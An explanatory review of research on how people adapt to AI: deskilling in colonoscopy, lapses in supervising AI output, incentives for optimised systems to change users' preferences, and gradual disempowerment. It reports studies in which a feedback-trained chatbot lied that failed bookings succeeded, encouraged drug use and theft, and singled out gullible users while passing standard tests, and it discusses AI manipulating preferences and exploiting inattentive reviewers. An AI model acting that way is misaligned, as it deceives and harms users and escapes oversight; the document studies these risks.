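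Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the detection rates in the table can be compared within a row but not between the two countries.

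| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods. The inexperienced doctors' last figure looks higher than their first, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did far fewer examinations in the last period. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but they didn't learn anything lasting from it.

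The Polish study has several weaknesses. It compared two periods without randomising doctors to use AI or not. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more people from their waiting lists, so doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find.

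The Norwegian trial was not randomised either, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. It would also have missed a fall in the detection of very small growths. The Polish results are consistent with such a fall, since the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Because the Norwegian result conflicts with that evidence, lasting loss of skill among doctors who use AI remains possible but not established.

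Even if AI did cause the Polish fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they had become less motivated and focused when working without AI. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegian doctors lost it permanently in the last period. This difference could matter because doctors who expect to have AI again the next day may find it harder to concentrate without it.

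The Polish figures also raise a problem for trials that compare AI with unaided work. With the AI, doctors did 2.9 points better than they did without it in the same months, but 3.1 points worse than they had before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group were already performing worse after exposure to it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the comparison doctors in each trial had used AI before.

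### Remedies for inattention

The simplest remedy is to check some outputs at random, however good the AI's record is. This provides new evidence, but slowly. If the AI's error rate has risen to 5%, a supervisor who checks 5% of outputs and catches 90% of the errors in them will find the first error after about 440 outputs on average, by which time the AI will have made about 22 errors.

An organisation can speed this up by planting errors. Suppose 0.5% of outputs contain a real error, so a check that finds every error is worth 0.5 to the supervisor but takes effort equivalent to 1. If the organisation also plants an error in 2% of outputs, and the supervisor loses the equivalent of 50 in embarrassment or pay for missing one, the value of a check rises to 0.5 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.5. The extra effort is justified only if real errors do more harm than the supervisor would otherwise take into account.

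There is little evidence that planting errors improves people's supervision of AI. Anthropic's experiment showed each tester only one planted command, and used it to measure attention. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues came closer to testing the idea, because participants saw which errors they had missed and then caught more. Its results also suggest that planted errors should be frequent and resemble the hidden errors that matter, since the effect of an obvious failure seemed to fade after a single correct task.

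Rewarding accuracy only partly helps. In the experiments on "I don't know" answers, people who could earn money for correct answers asked the AI less often and were more accurate, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* proposes paying a bonus for independent decisions to offset the effort of making them.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which explaining the AI's answers failed to reduce overreliance, and sometimes increased it by making people more confident in the system. An alternative is to use *cognitive forcing functions*, which make people think about the problem before or while they get the AI's help.

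One version is to hide the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence (it got 46 right and 76 wrong). Some people saw the AI's two most likely answers, while others answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. Seeing the answers helped a lot when the AI was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong, which is a sign of overreliance. People who worked on the parts didn't show this pattern, but they did 25 points worse than the first group on the questions the AI got right and not significantly better on those it got wrong. Hiding the answers therefore removed the sign of overreliance mainly by taking away useful help.

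Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long runs of approvals, but they tested neither measure. In the checking model, rotation has a drawback, since new reviewers check more only because they know less about the AI's record.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Regular practice without AI is the obvious way to preserve skill, but the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it arrived. If the AI did cause their detection rate to fall, that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

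## Does optimisation reward an AI for changing people?

A coding agent can get more of its changes approved when a reviewer stops reading closely, even if no one intended this. If developers trained the agent on approvals, anything it did that made reviewers less careful would raise its score. An *influence incentive* is a reward that a system gains by changing people instead of serving them as they are.

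### Better predictions or more predictable people

A system that predicts which articles people will click can become more accurate by getting better at prediction or by changing its audience so that prediction gets easier. Suppose half the readers of a news site are sports fans, whose clicks the system predicts correctly 90% of the time. The other half have varied interests, and the system predicts their clicks correctly only 50% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If dull recommendations drive away half of the second group, overall accuracy rises to about 77%, although the system is no better at predicting any reader's clicks.

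Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between a system having an incentive to change people and learning to act on it. The incentive is *present* if changing people would raise the system's score. It is *hidden* if the system would not learn to change them however long it trained, for instance because it learns only from immediate clicks and not from whether users return the next day. It is *revealed* if training would teach the system to change them. Engineers may rely on an incentive staying hidden without knowing that it exists, and a seemingly unrelated change to the training method can then reveal it.

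Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds one point. Always cooperating therefore earns 0 per round, while always defecting earns −0.5. Cooperating is like changing people now to score higher later. The researchers set the learner to count only the current round, so it should always defect, and with a basic training method it almost always did.

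They then added *population-based training*, a tuning technique that runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that had cooperated in the previous round tended to have higher scores, so the procedure kept them, and large populations often ended up cooperating even though the reward and the learner's one-round horizon had not changed. Even without this tuning, Q-learning cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its moves, so it credited the current move with points the previous one had earned.

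In a simulated news site, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. It caused more change only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good at its task to learn to change people's interests. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people, so it cannot show how much they change real people.

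### When the person's own standard moves

The designers of the news site could at least say what went wrong, since they wanted accurate predictions about the readers they had. It is harder to say when the aim is to satisfy people and the system can change what satisfies them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this case. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* keeps the states *s* and actions *a*, and adds

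- θ, the person's present frame of mind, which includes everything that affects how they judge an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- transitions T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so that an action can change the person as well as the situation;
- a separate reward function R_θ for each θ, which gives the score that a person in that frame of mind would assign.

"Maximise the person's reward" is now ambiguous because it doesn't specify which θ to use when calculating the reward. Adding θ to the state, as with gradual adjustment earlier, makes the person's development predictable but doesn't settle which θ to use.

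In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and one round without them turns him back. His scores for each round are:

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he starts out | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Over four rounds, the same two courses of action score very differently depending on which Bob evaluates them:

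| Whose preferences count | Conspiracy theories every round | Nothing every round |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 4 × −100 = −400 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| Bob's at the time of each action | −100 + 3 × 100 = 200 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| Bob's at the end | 4 × 100 = 400 | 4 × 10 = 40 |

The AI should leave Bob alone if we judge it by his initial preferences, but it should convert him if we use either of the other two standards, and he will then be pleased that it did.

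The middle row also shows why the horizon matters. Converting Bob gives a reward of −100 in the first round and 100 in each later one, while leaving him alone gives 10 a round. Over two rounds, converting him gives a total of 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three rounds, the totals are 100 and 30, so conversion is the better choice. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If the person's average long-run reward after the change can be higher than the best available without it, an AI that maximises reward as the person experiences it will have an incentive to influence them at any sufficiently long horizon.

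A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety, though. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but disappoints people later, so a system optimised only for the next step will choose it, while one optimised over a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Bob and for Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Many people would favour Bob's preferences from before the change, but Diana's from after it. No formula based on these numbers alone can give both answers, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

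The model doesn't limit how high or low Bob's scores can go, before or after his conversion. If Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could score it far below −100, but the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response. Adding up the scores of different selves also assumes that their units are comparable, which philosophers dispute.

### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could maximise. One test case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, describes a man called Derek who longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one.

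| Objective | Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at the time of each action | The AI converts Bob if there are at least three rounds |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The AI converts Bob even if there is only one round |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had by then without the AI | The AI makes Derek a poet, and improvements it could bring about in people's preferences don't count |
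| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at the time, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often the AI can do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | The AI chooses clickbait and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and the AI may still lead people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | The AI can act only if all of them agree |

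Derek's case shows why ignoring changes in preferences doesn't remove the incentive to cause them. His initial preferences give a poet's life a high score. An AI that optimises for those preferences will push him into that life and keep him there, even though he hates it by then.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires *unambiguous desirability*, which means a policy must score at least as high as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that no other beats by some of these preferences without scoring lower by others. Four rounds of conspiracy theories score −400 by Bob's original preferences, compared with 40 for doing nothing, so the rule protects him. But it also forbids the personal trainer from nudging Diana, which fails by the same margin.

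These objectives resemble methods already in use. Recommenders that learn from clicks over a long period approximate real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have persuaded or flattered them.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

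In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, and encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal to do so.

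In one experiment, a chatbot was trained on therapy-style conversations with simulated users, only 2% of whom rewarded harmful replies. It learned to recognise those users from hints about their character, such as being gullible, and behaved well with everyone else. The harmful behaviour would barely show in an average over all users. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

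Much of this behaviour deceived or flattered users without changing what they wanted. The clearest incentive to influence users arose when they were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic. Their results show that ordinary training can produce such strategies when feedback rewards them, but they cannot show how often real users' feedback rewards them.

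### Agreement that changes people's judgement

Some of that evidence comes from experiments with real people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 chatbots and found that the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The chatbots also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts they were tested on where the community had decided the writer was wrong.

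The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, who received either agreeable or less agreeable replies about a conflict with someone else. Two experiments used imagined conflicts, and in the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat. The table shows how people who received agreeable replies differed from the rest.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
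|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither a warmer tone nor the label made a significant difference to these two outcomes. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), covered the first and third experiments, with 1,604 people. In both, people rated the agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the agreeable AI more, and were more willing to use it again. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, which may be why people became less willing to make amends.

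Everyone in these experiments received one kind of reply or the other, so the gap could arise because agreeable replies made people surer of themselves, because the other replies made them doubt themselves, or both. The outcomes were also intentions that people stated straight after the replies, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts or whether they would actually have apologised.

The experiments show that training on ratings would favour replies that distort people's judgement, but it is less clear that the distortion itself earns the higher rating. People may enjoy agreement and become more self-righteous as a side effect. If so, a training method that removed every incentive to influence people would still produce the harm, because agreeing with people would earn higher ratings whether or not it changed them.

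Repeated use may add to these effects. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2025 study by Glickman and Sharot, which found that interacting with AI can change people's perceptual, emotional and social judgements, and that repeated feedback between people and AI can amplify biases.

### Influence that ratings miss

Ratings can also fail to reflect an AI's influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three drug companies' shares as investments, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The evidence supported several rankings, and the researchers decided in advance which one the AI would argue for. For half of the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their background and values, but used the same evidence and made the same recommendation.

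These tailored arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Yet the researchers detected no change in any of seven ratings, including trust, likeability and the quality of the replies, though a study of this size could have missed small changes. Matching the AI's conversational style to people's personalities had no reliable effect on their rankings.

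A company that trained its AI on ratings would therefore have gained little or nothing here from tailored arguments, but one that earned a commission on certain shares and trained its AI on sales would have gained a lot. The second company's customer surveys might have shown nothing unusual. Participants did report feeling more influenced when the arguments were tailored to them, so asking people directly about influence revealed a difference that did not show up in the ratings.

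### Training people to suit the algorithm

Developers can also change people on purpose. An algorithm that learns a goal from human comparisons relies on an assumption about how people choose between two examples of behaviour. A common assumption is that people prefer the example that earns more points in total. Another is that they prefer the example whose decisions are closer to the best possible ones. These assumptions can predict different choices. In a short clip, a delivery van that collects a few coins while driving away from its destination may earn more points than one that heads straight there but hasn't yet arrived.

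Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people how such a game awards points, then tried to make their choices fit one assumption or the other. Showing people the relevant number for each clip worked, and so did training them to calculate it. Rewording the question helped only in some cases. Training on one game carried over to judging clips from another for the simple total but not for the more demanding measure, perhaps because participants were tired by then.

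As with the news site that loses its unpredictable readers, the algorithm's model becomes more accurate because people change. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were trying to change how people express a goal without changing the goal itself. In the experiment, they knew the goal because they had taught it to the participants. Outside a laboratory, developers are trying to find out what people want, so it would be harder to tell whether the training had changed it.

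A better fit did not always help either. People trained to use the simple total followed it more closely, but algorithms that learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly.

### Does all useful advice change people?

Teachers, doctors and friends change people all the time, and an AI that never did so would be little use as a tutor or therapist. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This is the reverse of Bob's case, though some of those people might also have objected beforehand to having their beliefs changed.

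The argument is a good reason not to ban influence altogether, but incentives to influence people can still be harmful. Suppose an AI tutor's score depends on an exam that somebody else sets and marks. The tutor gains by changing the pupil only if the pupil learns what the exam tests. If its score depends instead on how satisfied the pupil feels, the tutor can also gain by lowering the standards the pupil uses to judge its work.

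### Aligning AI to how preferences develop

Some researchers want AI systems to support the development of people's preferences instead of satisfying a fixed set. Tomašev and colleagues model what happens if an assistant holds on to an old picture of its user. At each step, the assistant's picture M moves towards the user's values V at a rate λ. The user's values are pulled towards the assistant's picture with strength α, and towards E, the values that best suit current conditions, with strength *w*:

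change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The full model also includes friends' influence and random exploration. Without those, if conditions shift steadily by *v* per step, the user's values end up trailing behind by

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the gap is 0.1 without an assistant. An assistant with α = 0.2 that learns slowly (λ = 0.05) widens it to 0.5, while one that learns ten times as fast widens it only to 0.14. In the model, people use an assistant more when its estimate of their values is close to their current values, so they may keep trusting it while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and conclude that assistants should adapt as people change.

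The model contains no data from people, and it counts fitting in with current conditions as success. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society's direction is sometimes morally necessary. Quick adaptation also stops an assistant only from holding people back, not from changing them, since an assistant that had just converted Bob would adapt to the converted Bob.

### What separates teaching from manipulation

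Krueger and colleagues want to remove only the system's reward for changing people's preferences. They don't object to preferences that change because of good arguments or evidence. By this standard, a tutor may change a pupil's mind, provided its training didn't reward changes that made the pupil easier to please. The standard doesn't cover harm that occurs without such a reward, as may happen with agreeable chatbots.

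Under Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD rule, an AI's influence on a person is acceptable if they would prefer it to having no AI before the change, after it, and in any other frame of mind they could reach. Teaching reading would probably pass this test for most pupils. But the rule excludes much of what people value in a good coach, who makes them do things they resent at the time.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose work Tomašev and colleagues discuss, would weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves. For Bob, this means giving his original preferences a weight *q* and his converted ones 1 − *q*. Showing him conspiracy theories then scores 100 − 200*q* per round, and doing nothing scores 110*q* − 100. Converting him is wrong if *q* is above about 0.65, and nudging Diana is right only if her tired self has a weight below that. Whether changing someone counts as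 teaching or manipulation therefore depends on the weights, and somebody has to justify giving Bob's first self more weight than Diana's.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people's wants, goals, identities and values develop over time, partly through interaction, so an AI cannot avoid shaping them. It says acceptable influence should leave people's values coherent, based on sound knowledge and endorsed on reflection. Such influence should also stay within limits that prevent manipulation, and leave people better able to act for themselves. This comes closest to the ordinary idea of teaching, since a good teacher gives pupils the means to disagree. Bob's AI, by contrast, is not rewarded for helping him check what he reads.

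But a rule that limits manipulation cannot also define it, and whether people endorse a change on reflection depends on when they reflect. Bob, for example, endorses his conversion once he has been converted. Asking people in advance avoids that problem, and would let Diana's trainer nudge her if she had signed up for nudges while she had energy. But it creates a different problem when people later change their minds. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would hold her to a preference she may have good reason to drop, but agreeing would mean that her earlier instruction gave her no protection.

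## Does the assumption fail more as AI becomes faster and more capable?

Faster and more capable AI could make people's adaptation matter less or more. If developers replace a system every few months, people have little time to react to any one version. But a more capable system gives them more to react to, because it affects more of their work and they have more to gain by gaming it.

### How fast people and institutions change

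The board game Go has unusually good records of experts adapting to AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat a world champion, and other superhuman programs followed by the end of 2017. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by comparing the player's chances of winning after it with the chances after the best move a superhuman program could find.

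The quality of play had hardly changed in 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016–17. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before the programs appeared, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the index than other moves. Afterwards the difference was only 0.09.

Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain this. About 40% of players' moves matched the program's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) also found that Go players adapted, and that seeing how the AI reasoned seemed to improve their decisions.

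Go is close to a best case for fast learning because professionals play for a living and every game has a clear result. There was no comparison group of players without access to AI, but it's hard to think of another cause for such a sudden rise after six flat decades.

Whole industries take longer. According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), aviation deaths per passenger-kilometre fell about a hundredfold over 50 years, which means they halved roughly every seven and a half years. Better aircraft contributed to that fall as well as better rules, so the figure overstates how long a regulator needs to change a rule. Some institutions can move much faster. Trivedi and colleagues mention online platforms that give their written content policy to a language model, so they can change the policy without retraining anything.

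In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) assume that one cycle of AI training and deployment takes between three months and a year. They list both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 among the AI tools they used on the paper, which suggests that a single research project can span more than one version of a model.

| What changed | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Baseball umpires' strike zone, after a reversed call | Within the same game |
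| Reviewers' approval of coding agents' changes, from 28% to 42% | Up to seven months |
| An AI model, through one cycle of training and deployment | Three months to a year |
| The quality of professional Go | About two years |
| Aviation deaths per passenger-kilometre, down by half | Seven and a half years |

People therefore don't always adapt more slowly than AI models change. Individuals can adjust well within one model cycle, while a profession may need several and an industry dozens.

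### Can a capable system predict how people will respond?

A system that is good enough at modelling people could also learn the rule by which they adapt to it, and plan for their responses.

This has worked well enough to be useful on narrow, repeated tasks. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered people's choices, and the payment rule in Nairobi accounted for gaming. In both cases, the researchers had recent data from similar people doing much the same thing.

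Trivedi and colleagues doubt that prediction will work for capable systems in wide use, mainly because no past data show how people respond to something that has never existed. Evidence from Go partly supports them, because a forecaster with 66 years of game records would have expected the quality of play to stay flat. But anyone who knew that professionals study stronger opponents could have guessed that it would improve, though not which new moves they would try. Trivedi and colleagues also say that the kind of adaptation may be predictable even if the details are uncertain.

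They also argue that people react to being predicted, which makes the prediction wrong. But Perdomo proved that accurate prediction is possible however much predictions influence events, so this is less of an obstacle than it seems.

The number of people, organisations and algorithms involved is a further difficulty. An operator often needs only the total response, and individual errors may cancel out unless everyone reacts to the same signal. Trivedi and colleagues cite work on automated electricity demand, where many devices can respond to a price at the same time and then withdraw together.

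People may also become harder to predict as they get capable AI of their own. In a scenario from the same paper, diners' booking agents make phantom reservations to secure tables, and restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. People who let software respond for them can adapt as fast as the software does, so a system that relies on people adapting slowly may lose that advantage.

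Even if an AI's predictions were perfect, there would still be what Trivedi and colleagues call the problem of legitimacy. In an open society, people affected by an important decision expect to be able to challenge it, add what they know and ask for reasons. This is a good argument against letting an AI decide alone, but it doesn't show that the AI's predictions would be wrong.

### Does strong optimisation undermine itself?

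Trivedi and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the more aggressively a system exploits patterns in past behaviour, the faster it drives people to abandon them. They define two terms:

- *Endogenous non-stationarity* means that deploying a policy π changes the transitions P or the rewards R, because others adapt to it.
- The *train-test-deploy gap* is how much worse a policy does in use than on historical data: Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π), where J is the expected total reward.

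Suppose the reward is the share of an AI's errors that a reviewer catches. In the earlier example, the reviewer caught 72% at first and 27% six months later, so the gap is 45 percentage points.

A policy is *self-undermining* if a small change that improves its results on historical data makes its results in use worse. The paper's formal argument splits the effect of such a change in two:

change in results = direct gain if nobody reacts + effect of people's reactions

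It then assumes that

1. other people and systems choose best responses;
2. those responses vary smoothly with the policy;
3. the change would help if nobody reacted;
4. the reactions harm the system's results.

If people's reactions are large enough, the harm they cause outweighs the direct gain. This follows only because the argument assumes the two points most in doubt, that the reactions are harmful and that they are large. In the proof, "sufficiently aggressive exploitation" means only that people react strongly. The proof does not show that they react more strongly to a more capable system.

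People's reactions can also help. In the illustrative calculation for tennis, officials' reactions to review made it more valuable, so the gap was negative.

The regression from earlier can be adapted to test when the claim holds. A system gives weight θ to a feature whose true weight is 1. People now have no fixed budget, but shifting the feature by μ costs them (c/2)μ², so they shift it by θ/c. The system's loss beyond noise is

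½(1 − θ)² + θ⁴/(2c²)

The loss on historical data includes only the first term, which keeps falling until θ reaches 1. With c = 1, the full loss falls only until θ is about 0.59. Beyond that point, every improvement on the old data makes the deployed system worse. At θ = 1 the full loss is 0.5, the same as if the system ignored the feature. If shifting is ten times as hard (c = 10), the full loss falls until θ is about 0.98, and raising θ from there to 1 barely increases it.

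So more optimising power does harm here only if the system optimises its score on old data. If it minimised its loss in use, more power would help it find 0.59. Trivedi and colleagues direct their criticism at fixed tests and frozen reward models, and their argument is more convincing as a warning about those than as a general rule about capable systems.

Some of their evidence also doesn't fit their definition. They cite research in which people who rely on satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and treat this as a sign of self-undermining. The technology has changed people, but it hasn't become worse at giving directions. Search engines are a better example, because people and tools that try to push pages up the results adapt quickly to each change in the ranking rules. A popular search engine attracts more of this effort than an obscure one, which is a reason to expect stronger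 reactions as AI systems become more important, at least from people who profit from gaming them.

### When people respond too late

A different worry is that people will respond too slowly. Suppose a developer releases a new version every six months and tests each one on users for three months. The tool gradually weakens a skill that its users need, but nobody can measure the loss for two years, and employers take another year to change how they use the tool. By then the developer has released six versions. The developer could accurately treat people as fixed during each three-month test, but not over the full three years.

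Trivedi and colleagues connect this to the *Collingridge dilemma*. The harms of a new technology are hard to see, and by the time they are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is difficult. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* likewise argues that human institutions adapt too slowly for society to rely on them alone to make AI safe.

Being slower can give people power, because they in effect move first, but only when the faster side has to adjust to what they do. A developer doesn't have to adjust to users who haven't noticed that they are losing a skill. The worry therefore applies mainly to gradual changes in skills, norms and laws, and not to spammers, who notice at once when a filter blocks them.

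### When people's judgement no longer works

Late correction still assumes that people will eventually recognise what went wrong. In online posts from 2018, the researcher Wei Dai questioned this. Machine-learning models often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and an attacker can search for inputs that fool them. Dai argued that human values probably have the same weakness, so that people judge sensibly only within a limited range of situations. Even an AI that sincerely tries to help could push them outside that range. It could

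- give them new powers faster than their moral thinking can keep up;
- offer options that are as hard to resist as an addictive game, only more so;
- search for whatever they want most, and find the cases their judgement gets most wrong;
- produce moral arguments that are persuasive but mistaken.

Dai also expected people to use AI to manipulate each other's values, and thought attackers would have the advantage because they can easily measure whether a target's views have changed, and so can train an AI to change them. Defenders first have to separate manipulation from useful information, a distinction that is much harder to specify.

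Critics replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is unfamiliar, and that they have used such reasoning to cope with conditions very different from those humans evolved in. Dai accepted some of this, but thought that explicit reasoning often goes wrong in the short run and might fail against a powerful AI searching for its weaknesses. A commenter on one of Dai's posts trusted instinct more than reflection, because a gut feeling can stop someone whose grand theory calls for mass killing.

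Another critic asked how values could be wrong about themselves. Dai answered that people's reactions far outside familiar conditions may be close to random, and that there is no reason to treat a random reaction as what someone really wants.

The argument rests on an analogy, and nobody has measured the point at which conditions become too strange for people to judge soundly. The experiments with agreeable chatbots show that AI can distort people's judgement, but they involved ordinary conflicts. If Dai is right, learning the response rule would not solve the problem, because a system could predict perfectly how people react in strange conditions and their reactions would still be a poor guide to what is good for them.

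### Does cheap knowledge from AI make a society better informed?

People may also stop finding things out for themselves. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 agents in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. An agent can learn for itself, which carries a small penalty and often fails, or copy an AI without penalty. The AI's knowledge is only the average of the population's. Agents who behave correctly are more likely to survive, and new agents inherit the survivors' way of learning.

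The population's average understanding was 0.58 when every agent learned alone, and still 0.58 when agents could also copy the AI. When copying takes little effort, fewer agents learn for themselves, so less new information reaches the AI, until copying is no better than learning alone. Alan Rogers found the same paradox in 1988 for people who copy each other. Anyone who assumed that people would keep learning as before would miss this when predicting the AI's benefit.

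Collins and colleagues then varied how fast and how capable the AI was. Very infrequent updates did harm, especially in a fast-changing world, but more frequent updates helped only up to a point. The AI's ability to learn directly from the world mattered more. If it learned easily and accurately, the population's understanding rose substantially, but if it learned easily and was often wrong, understanding fell unless agents checked its output.

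This may help explain why Go players benefited. The strongest Go programs learn largely by playing against themselves, so players could learn something new from them. A chatbot that only repeats what people have written is more like the simulated AI that brought no gain, but one that runs code or experiments can add new knowledge.

Checking helped in the simulation even when the AI offered nothing new. If the AI is right 58% of the time and an agent's own learning succeeds 62.7% of the time, an agent that tries the AI first and learns alone when the AI is wrong succeeds 84% of the time (1 − 0.42 × 0.373). But this assumes that agents always recognise a wrong answer. The programmers who supervised a coding agent missed many hidden errors, so real people would gain less.

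In another version, each use of the AI made an agent 10% less successful at learning alone, so seven uses roughly halved its ability to do so. Understanding then settled below the level that agents who checked had reached without this loss. When agents could also learn from other people, although this carried a larger penalty, they used the AI less and understanding stayed high. This is somewhat reassuring, provided there are still knowledgeable people to learn from.

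### Losing control gradually

The *gradual disempowerment* argument holds that people could lose influence step by step as they rely more on AI, without any AI seizing power. Lo and Zhao credit it to a 2025 paper by Kulveit and others, and they model one way it could happen. Staying able to manage without AI costs people something in normal times and pays off only when AI fails. In the model, natural selection favours a share of people who keep this ability equal to

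chance of an AI failure per human generation / cost of staying independent

with a maximum of 1. Suppose the cost is 30%, there are 50 AI training cycles in a human generation, and people can control AI only if at least 40% of them stay independent.

| AI fails in | Chance of a failure per human generation | Share who stay independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of cycles | 39% | 100% |
| 0.2% of cycles | 9.5% | 32% |

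So greater reliability erodes control, much as a better AI can lead a supervisor to stop checking its work. Speed has the opposite effect here, because people live through more cycles in a lifetime and see more failures, which remind them why independence matters.

One reply, which Lo and Zhao themselves suggest, is that organisations can require people to keep their skills rather than wait for natural selection. People may also be able to regain lost independence. Norwegian doctors showed no significant lasting change in detection after a period of using AI, though that trial was small.

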